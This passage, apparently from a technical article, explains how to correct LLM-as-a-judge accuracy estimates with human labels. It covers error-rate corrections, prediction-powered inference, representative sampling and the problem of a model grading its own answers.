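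*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten right and ten wrong answers, then using the error rates estimated from it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In one of its examples, a judge with $s$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.3 needs about 200 human labels for an interval less than ten points wide.

If people have to label answers anyway, it may be simpler to estimate accuracy directly from their labels. The next table shows how many times more labels this would take than correcting a judge's score to the same precision. These figures hold if the judge grades a very large number of answers and researchers divide the labels ideally between right and wrong answers.

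| True accuracy | $s$ | $f$ | Labels for direct checking, relative to correcting the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

In the last row, using the judge saves no human labels. This happened often in the tests by Choi and colleagues, where only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model needed fewer human labels than direct checking. On a similar benchmark with images, no pair did. Those judges apparently relied on their own knowledge, so graders that compare answers with a good reference should save more. Even the favourable figures leave out the human labels needed to find enough wrong answers.

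The correction also requires $s$ and $f$ to be the same for the labelled answers and the answers being scored. This condition matters most for circularity because $f$ depends on the evaluated model. On AMA-Bench, the best memory system had a judged accuracy of 57.2%, with Qwen3-32B both writing and grading the answers. Correcting this with the GPT-5.2 error rates would give 58%. If the grader accepted 15% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, the right figure would be 54%. The correction can therefore fail when a model grades its own answers, which is when it is most needed, unless people label answers by that model.

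### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* is a more general method, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. In its simplest form, the judge grades all $N$ answers, people label a random sample of $n$ of them, and the average difference in the sample corrects the judge's total:

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} (H_i - J_i)$$

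Here $J_i$ is 1 if the judge accepts answer $i$ and $H_i$ is 1 if people do. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. People label 400 of them and find 22 that only the judge accepts and 10 that only the people accept. The average of $H_i - J_i$ is −12/400, or −3 points, so the estimated accuracy is 67%.

The 95% interval around this estimate is about ±2.9 points. Using only the human labels for the same 400 answers, it would have been about ±4.6 points. The interval is narrower with the judge because the judge and the people disagree on only 8% of the answers, so the differences $H_i - J_i$ vary much less than the labels.

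The corrected score is right on average even if the judge is inaccurate or isn't independent of the evaluated model. If the judge accepts many of the model's mistakes, those wrong judgments appear in the random sample, and the correction removes their average effect. A circular judge does make the corrected score less precise. Later versions of the method adjust the judge's weight, although Choi and colleagues note that choosing the weight from few labels adds uncertainty.

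The labelled sample has to represent the answers being scored. Suppose a judge has $s$ = 0.95 and $f$ = 0.10, and researchers choose a labelled sample in which half of the answers are wrong. The judge accepts 52.5% of them, so the average difference is −2.5 points. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, the judge accepts 69.5% of all its answers, and adding this difference gives 67%. Weighting each labelled answer by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects the error. The formula based on $s$ and $f$ gives the correct 70% without weights, as long as the labelled right and wrong answers are typical of their kind. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers the formula for this reason. The formula does not correct for a change in $f$, which may happen when the answers come from another model.

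Each evaluated model also needs its own labelled sample. If researchers pool the labels and subtract the same three points from every model's score, the gaps between the models don't change, including any gap that arose because the judge makes the same mistakes as one of the models. With separate samples, if two models' scores each have an interval of ±2.9 points, the difference between them has an interval of about ±4.1, so 400 labels per model aren't enough to confirm a three-point lead.

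Both corrections assume the human labels are correct. If people accept 5% of a model's wrong answers and the judge accepts the same ones, neither correction detects these mistakes. The only way to estimate how many remain is to have a second group of experts check some of the accepted answers, using sources beyond the reference.
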